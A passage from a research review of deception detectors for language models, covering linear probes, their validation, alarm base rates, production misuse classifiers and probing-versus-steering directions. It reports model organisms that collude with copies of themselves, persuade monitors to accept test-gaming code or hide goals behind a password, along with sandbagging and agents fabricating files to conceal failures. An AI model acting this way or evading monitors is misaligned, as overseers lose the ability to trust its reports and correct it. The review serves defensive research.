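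Smith and colleagues propose a type of test that would not need labelled examples. Two equally skilled players compete in a game that rewards lying, and only one has the detector. If the detector works, that player should win more than half the games. The detector might still succeed by a shortcut, such as recognising which role a player has, so researchers would have to vary the game.

There may also be no single internal property for a detector to find. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often attack by moving one piece out of another's way, yet have no component that represents this tactic. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, argue that researchers first need to understand how descriptions such as "deceptive" relate to the algorithms that models run. If different kinds of deception share no mechanism, a detector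 could succeed on every kind in the test and fail on a new one. Hopkins and colleagues found some sign of this. Their detectors transferred between situations that looked alike, such as two in which a model denied an ability, but not from factual lies to roleplay. However, these detectors worked by answering questions, and a probe might find a shared property that they missed.

Human brains are also broadly alike, which helped researchers apply an existing PCI threshold to new patients. Language models vary more. Gemma 3 27B judged the MASK prompts much more believable than the larger Gemini models did, so a prompt that leads one model to write fiction might lead another to attempt deceit. Smith and colleagues warn that a test designed for one model needs checking before anyone uses it on another. Further training can also change how a model represents the property a detector reads. But if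 a sound test exists, these differences mainly add work, because repeating a validation on a new model is far easier than repeating one on a new patient.

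## The case that an imperfect detector is enough

Although Smith and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet validate a deception detector, they accept that one with "any signal at all" could help reduce risk. Pragmatists build on this point, arguing that if a company uses a detector to choose which of a million transcripts its staff should read, it needs to know how often the chosen transcripts are worth reading, not whether the score reflects deception or something that usually accompanies it.

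### Weak and strong hopes

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, distinguish two hopes for lie detection. In the weak hope, a lie detector is one of several tools for auditing a model, so a moderate signal is enough, even if it comes from misbehaviour in general. In the strong hope, a detector supports high-confidence claims about what a model believes, even when the model does not cooperate. A developer could then make the detector a core part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

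The strong hope is attractive because a single bad action is hard to tell apart from a mistake. Evidence that a model holds a stable, harmful aim would be more useful for predicting what it will do next.

To support the weak hope, it would be enough to show that auditors with the detector find more problems than auditors without it. The strong hope requires confirmed lies to test on, and Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular because proving what the model believes is already a form of lie detection. The test can include only lies that someone knows how to detect in some setting, so a detector could pass and still miss better-hidden lies. After testing detectors on models trained to lie, Cooney and colleagues judged the strong hope out of reach for current methods and the weak hope plausible.

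### The argument for reading internals

The research non-profit FAR.AI is more ambitious. Its deception team's paper, *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), describes a danger in three stages. A model acquires the wrong goals, deceives its developers during safety tests, and then does harm once in use, for example by poisoning the training data of later models. A reliable detector would expose the deception during testing, so developers could correct the model and test it again.

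The main alternative is black-box monitoring, in which another language model checks the first model's outputs. The FAR.AI team built three model organisms to show how this can fail:

- One gave accurate safety judgements on nearly everything, but approved transcripts in which a copy of itself had helped with biological weapons. No label told it which transcripts were its own.
- Another wrote a program that worked only for the test case it had seen, then justified this with an argument that persuaded a weaker monitor. The monitor accepted the program even after a warning to look out for this trick.
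- The last always used the word "incidentally" when answering physics questions, and denied having this goal unless the questioner gave a password.

A linear probe computes a weighted sum, so it has no goals that could lead it to collude, and arguments cannot persuade it. It might also find a hidden goal that never appears in the text. These are good reasons to try probes, but the three examples show only that black-box monitors have weaknesses, not that probes succeed in the same situations. The FAR.AI team also assumes that strategic deception probably requires a model to represent both the truth and its own deception. Angelou and Smith's chess program gives a reason to doubt this assumption, because it uses a tactic without any component that represents that tactic.

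The team acknowledges that a probe may work less well in new situations than a language model with broad world knowledge, and recommends using both.

### The arithmetic of rare deception

Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive, and a detector catches 73.2% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones, like the corrected probe in Cooney and colleagues' role-playing test. Among 100,000 responses, it would flag about 73 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

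In general, the share of correct alarms is

h · r / (h · r + f · (1 − r))

where h is the hit rate, f is the false alarm rate and r is the share of responses that are deceptive. If one response in ten were deceptive, 89% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. At one in 10,000, fewer than 1% would be. When deception is rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more lies. At one in 1,000, a perfect hit rate would raise the share of correct alarms only from 7% to 9%, while a false alarm rate of 0.1% would raise it to 42%.

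A flag that is right 7% of the time is a good reason to look more closely, though a poor reason to withdraw a model. Of the 1,072 flagged responses, 73 are deceptive, whereas a reader would expect to find one in a random sample of the same size. Flagging helps only if the reader can recognise deception on a closer look, perhaps from an agent's log.

A second check can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose it catches 80% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, and auditors apply it only to responses that the detector has flagged. If the two make independent errors, 59 deceptive and 50 honest responses remain flagged, so 54% of the remaining alarms are correct. But the second check misses one in five of the deceptive responses that the detector had caught.

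The result is much worse if the same honest responses trigger false alarms in both the detector and the second check. For instance, a probe and a language model might both flag fiction about liars. The second check could then have a false alarm rate of 5% on honest responses overall but a far higher rate on those the detector flagged. The table shows the effect when the second check's hit rate stays at 80%.

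| Second check's false alarm rate on honest responses already flagged | Deceptive responses left | Honest responses left | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second check | 73 | 999 | 7% |
| 5% (independent errors) | 59 | 50 | 54% |
| 50% | 59 | 500 | 10% |
| 100% | 59 | 999 | 6% |

In the last row, the second check removes no false alarms but misses some of the lies, so the auditors would do better without it.

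Dependence between the two checks' errors also matters if auditors try to miss fewer lies by investigating every response that either check flags. Together, the checks would miss about 5 of the 100 deceptive responses if their errors were independent, but 20 if the detector also missed every lie that the second check missed.

### Probes in production

In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic both published descriptions of probes built to run on real traffic. The probes are meant to detect misuse by users rather than deception by the model.

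*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Cybersecurity experts labelled examples of attacks and of harmless requests that resemble them, such as a question about how hackers breached the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Because attacks are rare, the researchers chose thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. They counted a false alarm on a harmless security question as less bad than a missed attack.

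In their tests, the simplest design, a linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens, missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts full of code, where the average diluted the signal. A more elaborate probe, which averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result, missed only 3% of the long attacks, although it was trained only on short prompts. It raised false alarms on 0.7% of short, ordinary prompts, but it missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

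Combining this probe with a language model worked better than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. The probe classified the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system meant to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe monitors every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a language model trained as a classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because it escalates suspicious exchanges instead of refusing to answer. In a month-long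 trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of the escalated exchanges.

The flag rate does not measure how many flagged exchanges were harmful or how many attacks got through. Cunningham and colleagues relied for evidence on attacks on people who spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system. In about 198,000 attempts, these testers found one serious weakness, defined as a method that extracted detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. A language model graded the answers against a list of details a harmful answer would contain.

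The system also provides some evidence about whether the detectors' errors are dependent. On attempted attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a language-model classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone. This suggests that they miss different attacks, but doesn't show that their false alarms on ordinary traffic are independent. Some shared errors would be unsurprising, since the probe in this comparison learnt from another classifier's labels.

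Anthropic has also monitored activations on a large scale during reinforcement learning, as described in its April 2026 system card (a safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, a set of notes on that report, an automated pipeline searched for features associated with deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and other concerns. Features here are patterns that an algorithm finds in activations without labelled examples. The pipeline flagged transcripts in which a feature reached its 99th percentile, then grouped them and filtered them for concerning behaviour.

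This is the weak hope in practice, because the features only have to find transcripts worth examining. But it provides much weaker evidence about deception than the red-teaming results provide about weapons, because a percentile threshold selects the highest-scoring transcripts even if none are deceptive, and examining only those transcripts cannot show how much deception the features missed.

### Visible requests and hidden intent

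An expert can judge whether a request asks for help with a cyberattack. Kramár and colleagues suspect that some of their labels are wrong, but another expert can check them. The researchers could also hide a known attack in a long prompt and test whether the probe still detected it. Nobody can yet take a confirmed case of strategic deception and vary it in the same way.

*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that probes only postpone the work of understanding a model. Researchers can train a probe without knowing how the model works, but they may need that knowledge to validate it. The post says that probes are reasonable for detecting attempts to bypass safety training, but that testing them on hidden deception will require better ways to study either behaviour or internal mechanisms. Even setting a threshold is difficult, because researchers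 need scores from comparable harmless models to know whether a model's score is unusually high, and different training methods can change the length and style of a model's answers as well as its intentions.

One option is to choose a target that people can check. Smith and colleagues suggest specifying behaviours in current models, such as altering a program's tests so that the program appears to work. A detector for that behaviour would be useful whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone. Narrower targets may also make better probes. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing probes flag some responses that are not deceptive, and that training probes for specific kinds of deception improved results.

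### Cases that nobody has tested

The main objection to the pragmatic view is that success on known cases is weak evidence of success on the most dangerous ones. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommends measuring progress on practical tasks, but warns that a detector could excel on a benchmark by catching only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception.

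Experiments partly support this worry. Berger's probes often missed misleading true statements, and Hopkins and colleagues found that detectors trained on other kinds of lie could barely detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. An auditor who knows about a blind spot can cover it with another tool, but these studies could measure only the blind spots the researchers thought to test for.

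The objection is stronger against relying on the absence of an alarm than against following up alarms. An auditor who investigates an alarm may find other evidence that settles whether the response was deceptive, but when there is no alarm, there is nothing to follow up. In the earlier example, a response that raises no alarm has about a 1 in 3,700 chance of being deceptive, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the test. If the hit rate for a new kind of deception were only 10%, the chance would be about 1 in 1,100, barely lower than before the test, and the auditor would have no way of knowing which figure applied.

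Neel Nanda, one of Smith's co-authors, gives the pragmatists' reply in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda expects neither internal nor black-box methods to provide highly reliable safeguards against AI far more capable than people, at least without a major breakthrough. Rejecting every imperfect method would therefore leave developers with no safeguards. Nanda recommends a portfolio of defences that makes deception harder and riskier for the model. Internal methods would contribute evidence whose errors differ from those of the other tools.

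This is a good argument for running a detector, but it doesn't justify acting on the detector's score alone. A commenter on Nanda's post doubts that anyone could convince others that an AI is deceptive without behavioural evidence.

The standard of evidence a detector must meet depends on its use. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports a vote among researchers on what a paper about a detector must include. Support was almost unanimous for explaining how the ground truth was established, and 12 of 15 votes favoured requiring papers to document how well a method transfers to new settings. Participants also thought that safety claims about a deployed model should meet a higher standard than a paper exploring a new technique.

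Training a model against a detector requires a better detector than selecting transcripts does, because the model may learn to evade it. *Avoiding AI Deception*, another study from FAR.AI, found that lie detectors reduced deception under certain training conditions, including a high hit rate. A detector that misses a quarter of lies could be useful to an auditor but unsafe to train against, since the model might learn to tell the lies the detector misses.

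## Does the detector read the lie or the instruction to lie?

When every deceptive example in the training data comes with an instruction to deceive, a probe may learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie. This problem may affect one of the most influential deception probes.

### A probe trained on contrasting instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tested whether linear probes could detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B. One of their two training sets followed Zou and colleagues in placing each factual statement, such as one about the blue whale, after two contrasting instructions. One instruction told the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other replaced "honest" with "deceptive". The second training set contained responses to simple role-playing scenarios.

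The researchers inserted the statements in the contrasting pairs as if the model had written them as replies. They discarded the activations for the last five tokens, so that the remaining text ended before it was clear whether the statement was true. They then trained the probe to classify which of the two prompts came before the statement.

The tests were more realistic. One used the scenario that Shkolnikov later rebuilt, in which the model could conceal insider trading from its manager. In another, the model deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the test sets. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues called the approach promising but not yet a robust defence.

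The hit rate on the role-playing test fell from at least 96% to 73.2% once Cooney and colleagues corrected the threshold error. The original threshold must have been too low, so it would have flagged more than the intended 1% of harmless chats. The correction does not affect AUROC.

Neither figure shows what the probe responds to. The insider trading result is the best evidence that the probe learnt more than the wording of its training prompts, because nobody in that scenario tells the model to lie. But a scenario about concealing a crime may resemble a prompt about deceptive people in many ways besides the model's intent.

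### How often the two labels agree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses the term "perfect aliasing" for training data in which two possible labels always agree. A probe trained on such data could have learnt either one. In deception research, the two labels are often "the model was told to lie" and "the model lied".

Suppose researchers ask a model each question twice, once with an honest instruction and once with a deceptive one. If d_honest and d_deceptive are the shares of answers that are lies under each instruction, the two labels agree at the rate

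γ = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

The labels agree whenever the model tells the truth under the honest instruction or lies under the deceptive one. The formula assumes that every answer is either true or false, that the deceptive instruction calls for a lie on every question, and that the two instructions are equally common.

For example, a model might lie on 2 of 100 questions under the honest instruction and on 97 under the deceptive one.

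| Instruction | Lies | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 98 |
| Deceptive | 97 | 3 |

A probe that detects only the instruction would flag all 100 answers in the bottom row and be right about 195 of the 200 answers, an agreement rate of ½(0.98 + 0.97) = 0.975. It would be wrong only about the two lies told under the honest instruction and the three true answers given under the deceptive one, so only these five answers can distinguish it from a perfect lie detector.

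Researchers can therefore test a probe on the answers where the labels disagree, if they have enough of them. To expect n such answers, they need n / (1 − γ) answers in total. In this example, they would need about 1,000 answers to get 25. If the model always obeys, γ is 1 and the labels never disagree, however much data they collect. Jayabahu measured a γ of 1.000 for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 14B under a standard pair of instructions, and 0.785 for Llama 3.1 8B, which obeyed less reliably.

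A test can also fail to separate lying from the instruction to lie. Cooney and colleagues' trivia test pairs prompts that encourage honesty with prompts that encourage lying, so a probe that detected the encouragement rather than the lie could also do well. Their rebuilt version of the contrasting-instruction probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.84 on this test across 31 models, but its accuracy fell sharply on models trained to lie.

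The formula does not apply directly to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' contrasting pairs, because the model never chose whether to lie. The same statement follows both prompts, so the training label does not indicate whether the statement is false. The probe can learn only from the instruction and its effect on how the model processes the statement. That effect might include something like an intention to deceive, but we cannot tell from the training data.

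Jayabahu built a similar training set with inserted replies that made no claim about the fact in question, so none of them could be a lie. Probes still distinguished the honest instruction from the deceptive one, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.95 on new questions and new wordings. A high score on this kind of data is therefore not evidence that a probe detects lies.

The wording of the training instructions also strongly affects how well a probe works on other datasets. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance for Gemma 2 9B and 71.0% for Llama 3.3 70B, while the choice of training facts explained less than 5% for either. A probe trained on the standard pair of instructions had an AUROC of 0.984 on a game in which the prompt explicitly tells the model to lie, but only 0.374 on one set of questions from MASK. Training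 on a pair about lying under pressure raised the MASK figure to 0.697, although the researchers chose that pair after seeing the test results.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* interprets these results as evidence that probes trained on instruction pairs detect intent, and that different kinds of deception need different probes. The results would look much the same if each probe instead detected situations resembling its training instructions, because changing the instructions would matter far more than changing the facts in either case.

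### Making the labels disagree

Jayabahu also studied a game in which the labels do not always match. The system prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should tell the truth to a user who claims to be an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. The letters that stand for the two values change with each question, so a probe cannot learn the value from the letter the model is about to write. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing this way until it answered every rival falsely.

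With allies, the true value and the answer the game calls for are identical, so a probe trained only on those conversations could learn either. With rivals, the two are opposites, and the ally-trained probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true value, so it ranked these conversations almost perfectly backwards. The same scores had an AUROC of 0.994 for the answer the game called for. Someone who assumed this was a truth probe might have concluded that the model had learnt to hide the truth from it.

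Jayabahu then trained a probe on conversations with both allies and rivals, labelled with the true value. Its AUROC on conversations with rivals was 1.000 for all three separately trained copies of the model, so the activations still contained the true value. This probe had about twice as many training examples, which may explain some of the improvement. It also needed labelled lies, which an auditor may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying.

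Even the better probe detects the secret value, not whether the model is lying about it. To detect a lie, an auditor would have to compare the probe's output with the model's answer. Because the prompt states the value, the probe might also only be finding a stored copy of the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. The probe performed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in deeper layers, which suggests it was not just finding a copied token. However, Jayabahu could not get any model to lie reliably on this version.

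Testing a probe on more data of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. In another experiment, Jayabahu trained two truth probes on ally conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, using differently worded system prompts. Both classified new ally conversations perfectly, but on the same conversations with rivals instead of allies, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

The tests by von Klinski and colleagues pull truth apart from three other properties that a probe might detect:

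- To separate truth from obedience, they asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule and the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it.
- To separate truth from probability, they showed the model a scoring rule that rewarded false answers, with examples, so that it became more likely to give a false answer.
- To separate truth from a character's beliefs, they had the model play someone who privately believed something false, without telling it to express that belief.

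Each of the eight published probes failed at least one of the three tests. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new linear probe on simple facts, including answers that conflicted with an instruction, and it passed all three. Better training data can therefore remove some shortcuts without a more complex probe. The obedience test was easier for the new probe, though, because its training data included the same kind of conflict.

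### False statements that deceive nobody

Another way to separate the labels is to find false statements that are not meant to deceive. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' two probes on harmless situations, where every alarm is a false positive. In one, the model plays a student in a rehearsal and recites an excuse about a grandmother's surgery. In others, it makes sarcastic remarks about the *Mona Lisa* or plays a game called Wrong Answers Only.

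Both probes wrongly flagged between 87% and 100% of the sarcastic remarks, game answers and recited lines. Their false alarm rates were below 36% when the model translated or paraphrased a deceptive line, or spoke as an alien new to Earth. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, the probe trained on role-playing flagged 96% of the answers, and the one trained on contrasting instructions flagged 4%.

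False statements alone cannot explain these results, because the model also repeats someone else's false claim when it translates. In the recital, however, it speaks as the person making the excuse, which may be what triggers the detector. Gupta and colleagues note that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already acknowledged that their own probes may detect topics related to deception.

How damaging this is depends on the probes' purpose. A model playing Wrong Answers Only knowingly says something false, so a lie detector should raise an alarm under the broad definition of lying used by Cooney and colleagues. But the stated target was strategic deception, and for a detector of that, the alarm is a mistake. The low false alarm rate for the alien is also less reassuring than it looks, because some of its answers may be true. In Gupta and colleagues' example, the alien correctly names Russia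 as the largest country.

### Deception without an instruction

A more direct test is to train a probe on instructed deception and apply it to deception that nobody requested. This is stricter than testing the probe on held-out examples of instructed deception, and it resembles the mouse experiment that left one anaesthetic out of the training data entirely.

In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) ran this test in both directions on Llama 3.1 70B. Every system prompt described a scenario and stated a relevant fact, which a user then asked about. In the instructed version, the prompt told the model to be honest, make something up or leave something out. In the spontaneous version, the scenario only gave the model an incentive to mislead, and another language model judged whether it had done so.

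| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Instructed deception | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous deception | Instructed deception | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.893 | 0.918 |

The perfect score in the top row means little, because Luikham labelled the instructed answers by their instructions. The second row is more informative because that probe's training data contained no instructions to lie, so it must have learnt something else that the two kinds of deception share. It may still have learnt features of misleading text, since the judge labelled the spontaneous answers by their content.

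The bottom row shows that a probe trained on instructed examples also transfers, though less well. This result may overstate the transfer, because it is the best from several choices of where in the text to train and apply the probe. A probe trained on instructed examples to tell invention, omission and honesty apart transferred badly, correctly classifying only 16% of spontaneous inventions and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

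Luikham also compared the directions for the two kinds of deception using their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Across the tokens of the answer, the cosine was 0.52 for invention and 0.44 for omission, compared with 0.011 expected by chance. The directions overlap, but even for invention, the shared component makes up only about 27% of each direction's squared length.

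The cosines were only 0.05 and 0.01 at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. A probe trained and tested there on spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.53, barely better than guessing. An instruction to lie is already present at that point, but a model without one may not yet have selected an answer.

These results come from one model, tested on scenarios written by another. On 120 responses, the judge's labels matched Luikham's hand labels 85% of the time for invention and 82% for omission. The judge sometimes wrongly counted an answer as an omission just because the answer did not repeat every detail of the stated fact.

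*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found that detectors performed much worse on spontaneous deception than on instructed deception. Across two models and two ways of training the detector, AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 for instructed deception and between 0.53 and 0.72 for spontaneous deception. The detector for Llama 3.3 70B still had an overall AUROC of 0.98, because only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive test responses came without an instruction to deceive, so near-random performance on them hardly lowered the score.

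An informal test of five smaller models, published as a forum post, also found poor transfer between datasets. Probes averaged an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91 on the dataset they were trained on, but 0.468 on the others. This test deserves less weight, partly because the small models were processing answers that Llama 3.3 70B had written. One of the three datasets consisted of multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have failed because the format changed.

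Luikham's results show that a probe trained on instructed deception can detect some spontaneous deception, but the drop in performance varies too much between studies to assume the probe will work in a new setting.

### Signals before an agent decides

The best evidence that probes can do more than detect instructions comes from agents that nobody told to lie. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B tasks with an obstacle, such as a broken tool or a missing file. The agent could report the problem or hide it, for example by fabricating the file.

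For each run, the researchers identified the step at which the agent's behaviour first revealed whether it would be honest or deceptive. Their detector used only activations from before that step and scored each run by its similarity to past honest and deceptive runs. On 500 new runs, half of them deceptive, AUROC was 0.894. When the researchers also removed the seven steps before the revealing one, AUROC was 0.904. However, the second figure can only come from runs with more than seven earlier steps, which may be easier to predict.

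Average AUROC rose from 0.512 one step into a run to 0.800 ten steps in. The signal therefore seems to build up as the agent works, although it fell back towards chance at the eleventh step.

The agent was given no instruction to lie and had not yet written anything deceptive, but the detector might still have picked up features of the task. Because the agent always chose its most probable next token, a given task would usually end the same way, so anything distinctive about the task could help predict the outcome. The researchers trained the detector not to rely on differences between their five types of task, but tasks of the same type also differ. The detector's near-random result after one step is some evidence against this explanation, because the agent had already read the task by then. It would be useful to test how well a classifier could predict the outcome from the text of the same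 steps.

Zhang and colleagues provide related evidence from everyday tasks, using labels based on what agents did and reported. Besides their probe for false claims, they tested a combined detector that also covered concealment and evasive wording. It had an AUROC of 0.943. With thresholds set to flag 2% of harmless turns, it caught 14 of 39 deceptive runs. These probes use another model's activations to score reports the agent has already written, so they do not predict deception in advance.

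Li and colleagues caution that their labels describe behaviour, not intent. An agent's activations might predict a false report because the agent is planning one, because it has lost track of the task, or because it tends to claim success after many failed attempts. An auditor would find a warning useful in any of these cases, but only the first would be strategic deception.

To help distinguish an agent that is misleading the user from one that is confused, researchers could copy a run just before the decisive step. They would tell one copy that the user will see the full log and give the other an equally long message about something irrelevant. If the agent was planning to mislead the user, the detector's score should fall in the first copy. A confused agent would probably make the same false report in both.

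## Does the direction that steers a state also detect it?

Researchers can add a linear probe's direction to a model's activations and see what changes. If steering along a deception probe's direction makes the model deceive people more often, the model apparently uses what the probe detects. That conclusion requires evidence other than the probe's score.

### Why the probe's own score proves nothing

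Steering changes a probe's score from s = w · h + b to

w · (h + αv) + b = s + α(w · v)

When researchers steer along the probe's own direction, v = w and the score rises by α‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w. This follows from arithmetic, whatever the model does. A probe trained on random labels would respond as reliably as a perfect lie detector, so the rise is not evidence that the probe detects the state.

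Choosing another direction may not help. Let δ be the average activation over lies minus the average over honest answers. The probe's average score is higher for lies by w · δ, and adding δ to any activation raises its score by the same amount. Any probe that scores lies higher on average therefore responds to δ, whether it detects lies or the instruction to lie.

The model's behaviour is independent evidence if random directions have a smaller effect, because the equation does not determine what the model will write.

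A second probe at a later layer provides weaker evidence because it may detect only what is left of the steering vector. Each layer adds its output to the activations it receives, so the vector stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it. If researchers steered at only one layer, they can isolate the model's response to steering by subtracting the added vector αv from the later activations before applying the second probe.

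Researchers can also change the state without using a probe, such as with a prompt. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to edit activations without a probe, and measures the result with a separate validation probe. This avoids the circularity of using the same probe to change the state and measure it, but two probes trained on similar data can make the same mistake. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an intervention on completeness C (how fully it changes the target property) and selectivity S (how little it changes other properties), and combines them as 2CS/(C + S). An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective but has a completeness of 0, so its combined score is 0.

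### Why the best detector may steer poorly

A good detector needs a large gap between lies and honest answers relative to the ordinary spread of scores within each group. Suppose both groups have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. A direction w separates the group averages by w · δ, while the scores within each group have a variance of wᵀΣw. The ratio

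(w · δ)² / (wᵀΣw)

is largest when w is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ. If the activations follow normal distributions, no other score has a higher AUROC. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on activations that vary a lot for unrelated reasons.

Steering has a different purpose from detection. Adding δ moves the average honest activation exactly to the average lying activation, however much activations vary within each group.

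The two directions can differ widely even in a model with only two activations. Suppose honest answers average (0, 0) and lies average (3, 1), so δ = (3, 1). The activations vary independently, with variances of 9 and 0.1. Then Σ⁻¹δ = (3/9, 1/0.1) = (0.33, 10). The cosine of the angle between δ and Σ⁻¹δ is 11/(3.16 × 10.01) = 0.35, so they are about 70 degrees apart. The table compares the two directions as detectors and shows where the average honest activation ends up when pushed along each by the length of δ.

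| Direction | AUROC as a detector | Average honest activation after the push |
|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.78 | (3, 1) |
| Σ⁻¹δ | 0.99 | (0.1, 3.2) |

The better detector relies almost entirely on the second activation, which differs less between lies and honest answers but is much less noisy. Steering along the detector's direction hardly changes the first activation but pushes the second about seven standard deviations past its average for lies. If later layers depend mainly on the first activation, the model's behaviour may barely change.

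A probe can put weight on an activation that lying does not change. Suppose lying raises the first activation by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The best detector is then proportional to (1, −0.9). Almost half of its weight is on the second activation, because subtracting that activation removes noise that the two share.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use a result from neuroimaging to connect the two directions. Multiplying the best detector's weights by the covariance of the activations gives a multiple of δ. Researchers with a good linear probe can therefore estimate how the activations change with the state this way, instead of reading it directly from the weights.

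None of this proves that models respond most strongly to δ. If later layers used only the second activation in the first example, the detecting direction would steer better than δ. Experiments are needed to determine which direction works better in a given model.

### Comparing the two in real models

Sadeghi and Becker tested a series of directions running from near Σ⁻¹δ to δ itself, given by

(Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

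where I is the identity matrix. A small λ keeps most of the correction for covariance, and a large one leaves almost pure δ. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and two concepts, the truth of an answer and the sentiment of a review. To stop a direction from winning merely by disturbing the model more, they compared steering effects at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

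The best detectors had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for δ. But for truth, a direction at or near the best detector shifted the model's preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as δ did. Across ten layers in each model, the best steering direction was closer to δ than the best detector was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

Sadeghi and Becker assumed that only the part of a push that lies along δ affects behaviour, and used this to correctly predict where steering would work best for both concepts in all three models. But the assumption is too simple to predict the size of every effect. For truth in Gemma, they predicted that a direction near the best detector would steer 33% as strongly as δ, but it steered 64% as strongly.

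The evidence for sentiment depended more on the set-up. Sadeghi and Becker first found that a direction near the best detector steered 76% to 100% as strongly as δ. When they used the same texts for detection and steering, the range fell to 22% to 54%. They consistently found that detection and steering work best along different directions, but the exact position of the best steering direction is less certain.

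*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparent counterexample. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions in the system prompt and the user message, such as to answer in JSON or in plain text. A direction they call the "IID mass-mean" predicted which instruction the model would follow with a balanced accuracy of 0.97. But steering along it raised compliance with the system prompt only from 13.2% to 15.6%, and caused refusals and repetition.

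The direction's formula is Σ⁻¹δ, although its name suggests the mean difference δ. According to the derivation, Σ⁻¹δ should detect the state well but may steer it poorly, while δ should steer it well. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.022 across layers. Plain δ predicted the outcome with a balanced accuracy of only 0.81. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not steer along δ, so their experiment supports only the derivation's claim about detection.

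The study's most successful steering direction was the average of four logistic-regression probes, one for each of four conflicts, which raised compliance to 53.0%. At a lower strength, the average reached 39.5%, while the individual probes reached between 11% and 26%. Averaging may have cancelled features specific to each conflict, but the derivation does not predict this result. Checking the text of the responses was also essential, because in one setting where compliance appeared to double to 27.6%, 98.3% of the responses were repetition loops.

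### Detecting a fact and controlling a response

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between the detecting and steering directions for two behaviours in Gemma 2 2B. The first behaviour was wrapping JSON in code-block markers. One vector detected the markers and, when added, removed them from every response, while none of 100 random directions removed any. Because they used this same vector for both detection and steering, the angle was necessarily 0 degrees. A detecting direction that they built from activations was nearly perpendicular to the vector.

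The second behaviour was inventing answers about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. From the fifth layer on, a probe separated invented entities from real ones perfectly. A direction for detecting invented entities lay about 83 degrees from the direction for refusing to answer (a cosine of 0.12). Unrelated directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activation space have cosines of around 0.02, so the detection and refusal directions were weakly related.

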